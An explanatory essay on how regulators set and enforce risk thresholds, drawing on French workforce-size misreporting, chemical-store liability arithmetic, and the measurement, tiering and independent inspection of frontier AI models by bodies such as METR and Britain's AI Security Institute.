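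Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They also found a surprising saving equal to 94% of one worker's pay, which they thought might come from keeping better staff records. At 50 employees, the net cost was 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay. A small jump like this at a boundary can be enough to change what firms do. The researchers put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

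A size threshold may change only what firms report. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported fewer staff than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

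Firms could misreport their size with little consequence because it did not change their tax bill and inspectors paid little attention to it. But trade unions looking for firms without a works council could usually see only the declared size. The share of firms with an active works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when *declared* size passed 49.

Askenazy and colleagues conclude that their results partly undermine the large estimates of economic damage. Garicano and colleagues had also seen a weaker jump in payroll data, but argued that their estimate rested mainly on the shortage of larger firms. The size of the economic cost is still disputed, but there is strong evidence of false reporting.

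For dangerous activities, staying just below a duty's threshold has a very different effect from misreporting. If duties begin at 25 tonnes of chlorine, an owner who keeps 24 to avoid them is at least keeping a little less chlorine, but one who reports 24 and keeps 40 escapes the duties and leaves the neighbours in more danger than the regulator knows about.

France's way of softening its workforce thresholds would not suit dangerous activities. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025) examines how firms behave near those thresholds after a 2019 law softened them. Under that law, many duties begin only once a firm has been at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. A growing employer may deserve that time to adjust, but people living beside a growing store of dangerous material should not have to wait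 five years for an alarm.

Regulators would do better to use records that someone else keeps, such as a supplier's chlorine invoices or a data centre's bills for computing time, and to add up everything one company controls. They can also phase in duties as a company approaches the threshold, so that it gains little by staying just below it.

### Which tier, when nobody is sure

An inspector can weigh chlorine but has no comparable way to measure an AI system's ability to do research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability is getting harder to measure. METR, the nonprofit where they work, tests AI systems partly by comparing them with skilled people on the same tasks. In March 2025, the best models completed about half of the tasks that took a person an hour. Public models now do the same for tasks of up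 to 27 hours, as long as the answers can be checked, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the length would more than triple during a six-month safety review, so a model could pass the review and its successor could be well over the threshold before anyone had tested it. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them.

Longer tasks take more human time to calibrate, and some important abilities have no checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves and found none useful.

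One of Anthropic's thresholds shows how hard it can be to tell which side of a line a company is on. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic will cross it when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of its study of the company, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

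That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did not settle whether progress had reached the threshold of 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. AI may also have been contributing to research during METR's comparison period, in which case the two rates are measured from different baselines.

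A regulator can choose a tier without knowing which side of the line a system is on. Suppose wrongly choosing the lower tier costs £99 million in expected harm, and wrongly choosing the higher one wastes £1 million on safeguards. If *p* is the chance that the system is over the line, the average cost is £99*p* million for the lower tier and £(1 − *p*) million for the higher one. These are equal when *p* is 1%, so the regulator should use the higher tier whenever *p* is above that. If the first mistake cost only nine times as much as the second, the threshold would be 10%.

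The regulator should expect to usually be wrong, because missing a dangerous model costs far more than overregulating a harmless one. If 50 models each have a 2% chance of being over the line, putting them all in the higher tier wastes about £49 million on 49 harmless models. Putting them all in the lower tier avoids that waste but lets one dangerous model through on average, at a cost of £99 million.

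Passing a safety test may not be enough to justify placing a model in the lower tier. Suppose that tier requires the chance that a model is dangerous to be below 1%, and that 95% of safe models pass the test but so do 5% of dangerous ones. If a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, passing reduces that to about 0.6%, which is low enough. If the chance was 30%, passing reduces it only to about 2.2%, which is too high. As developers build more capable models, the chance of danger before testing rises, so passing the same test becomes weaker evidence that a model belongs in the lower tier.

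These calculations depend on the cost ratio, which is a guess. The HSE likewise has no algorithm for its disproportion factor. If a regulator thinks the ratio is 999 to 1, a system belongs in the higher tier unless the chance of danger is below 0.1%. Few tests could show that, so nearly every system would end up in the higher tier and the scheme would no longer be graded. Better tests would protect the public and save developers money, since models identified as harmless would no longer need the extra safeguards.

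### What ignorance should do to a duty

Sometimes nobody can estimate even roughly how likely it is that a system is over the threshold. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that such ignorance should not lower the duty when the possible harm is human extinction caused by AI. A developer might argue that it should, because nobody can owe precautions against a danger they could not foresee. But the paper points out that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. They say that its probability is unclear and that nobody can therefore dismiss it.

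Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law that, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed that AI could lead to a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that informed people are worried, which is a reason to investigate, but it cannot establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

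The argument from foreseeability fails once an operator knows that it does not understand the risks. Someone who finds an unlabelled drum in a cellar cannot foresee exactly what its contents will do, but can foresee that they might be poisonous.

There is also a practical reason not to let ignorance lower the duty, which is that people can choose to stay ignorant. Suppose a test costs £1 million, a dangerous system needs £50 million of safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. Testing then costs the developer £6 million on average: £1 million for the test plus a tenth of £50 million. Whether it is worth testing depends on what the law requires of an untested system:

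| Treatment of untested systems | Developer's average cost without testing | Developer's average cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier until somebody shows danger | £0 | £6 million |
| Higher tier until the developer shows safety | £50 million | £6 million |

A developer who cares only about money will avoid the test if the law puts untested systems in the lower tier, but will be eager to run it if the law puts them in the higher tier.

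If no affordable test can reduce the ignorance about how much harm an agent could do, the higher tier of duty could become a permanent ban. A strict enough version of the precautionary principle would forbid almost anything new, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Precautions can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine. A regulator should therefore require a plausible account of how serious harm could occur before raising the duty.

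When such a route exists but nobody can estimate the odds, the most useful duties are the ones that keep mistakes small and reversible. A developer can release a system to a thousand users before a million, keep it on servers where it can be switched off, and wait before publishing the weights. Each step produces evidence that helps the developer decide on the next one.

### Harm too large to pay for

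Under strict liability, an owner's reason to take care grows with the possible damage, but only until the damage exceeds what the owner can pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Someone who could cause £1 billion of harm but owns £20 million has at most £20 million to lose, and will take only as much care as a loss of that size justifies.

At the chemical store, such an owner would choose precautions as if the worst accident cost £20 million. Replacing H with 20 in the earlier formula, ln(0.2H) / 2, gives about £0.69 million a year:

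| Neighbours within reach | Loss in an accident | Spending if the owner could pay in full | Spending with £20 million | Chance of an accident with £20 million, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £10 million | £0.35 million | £0.35 million | 1 in 20 |
| 50 | £100 million | £1.50 million | £0.69 million | 1 in 40 |
| 500 | £1 billion | £2.65 million | £0.69 million | 1 in 40 |

The store near 500 people should have a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident but has a 1-in-40 chance, so the expected harm is £25 million a year instead of £0.5 million.

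Negligence law does somewhat better, because an owner who takes enough care owes nothing. At the largest site, the owner with £20 million can spend the required £2.65 million on care, or spend £0.69 million and expect to pay about £0.5 million a year in damages. The second option is nearly £1.5 million cheaper. Taking the required care becomes cheaper only for an owner with more than about £370 million, which is still far less than the £1 billion at stake.

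Compulsory insurance can restore the missing incentive if the insurer inspects the store. Suppose the law requires cover for the full £1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. Spending £2.65 million on precautions instead of £0.69 million would cut the owner's premium from £25 million to £0.5 million, so the owner would choose the better precautions. But if the insurer cannot see what the owner does, the premium will be the same whatever the owner spends, and an insured owner has no financial reason to spend anything. The chance of an accident would return to 1 in 10, which is worse than with no insurance. A sensible insurer would expect this and charge £100 million, and the store would probably close.

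There is also a limit to how much insurers can cover. According to Kierans and colleagues, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. This arrangement helps victims get paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

A rich company can recreate the problem by passing liability to a poorer one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of the British Parliament, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to do this to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have less money and are worse placed to spot risks. If a developer worth £10 billion passes liability for a £100 million loss to a deployer worth £2 million, the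 victims bear £98 million and the developer has less reason to prevent the loss. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

For the largest dangers, the law has to require precautions before an accident happens. A regulator can refuse to let the store open without £2.65 million of precautions, however little the owner has. In his wider work, Shavell treats inability to pay as one of the main reasons to prefer safety regulation to liability. Regulation and liability can also be used together, because a regulator may overlook a cheap improvement that an owner facing damages would notice. But damages cannot be the main safeguard where an accident could bankrupt everyone responsible or kill the people who would have sued.

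### Who draws the line and who checks

A regulator cannot enforce a limit on danger until someone has decided how much is acceptable. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of power to inspect models, demand evidence of safety before release or stop a release.

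An official with the power to stop a release needs to know beforehand how much danger would justify using it. Otherwise the official will have to invent a threshold under pressure, while a company waits to launch.

The committee of MPs wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament. At present, AI developers largely set the thresholds that matter most, and Anthropic's 2026 revision shows that a company can change them when competition makes them inconvenient. Engineers can estimate that a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, but they are not trained to judge whether the neighbours should have to live with that risk. A company that profits from the risk is a poor choice to make that judgement for the people who bear it. Ministers made such a judgement at Canvey Island, and voters could at least remove them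 from office.

Britain has limited control over the most advanced AI models because most of their developers are American or Chinese and outside its jurisdiction. It could set conditions for companies that sell to its public, but it could not recall model weights already downloaded. The committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

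Checking compliance is separate from setting the threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee notes that this does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with the company. The Tony Blair Institute argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, to protect its standing as an independent technical body. That is reasonable if another body has the power to act on the AI Security Institute's findings.

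California lets companies design their own safeguards and relies on the government to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) defend this as a way to gather evidence, because rules made too early might lock in bad methods and waiting for proof might leave people exposed. But they leave California with hard choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first. They also conclude that the state must strengthen its capacity to test and assess models.

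Few people could do that work, and companies want to hire them too. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. Another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Public bodies may have to pay much higher salaries than usual and restrict how soon inspectors can join a company they have inspected.

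Outside checkers also depend on what a company lets them publish. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its study of AI research, but Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether those conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing but could not judge it.

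A public inspector could read the full evidence under a duty of secrecy, as tax inspectors read company accounts, and publish a verdict. Outsiders would still have to take much of the verdict on trust, but the company would not have chosen the inspector and could not withhold the evidence or edit the verdict.
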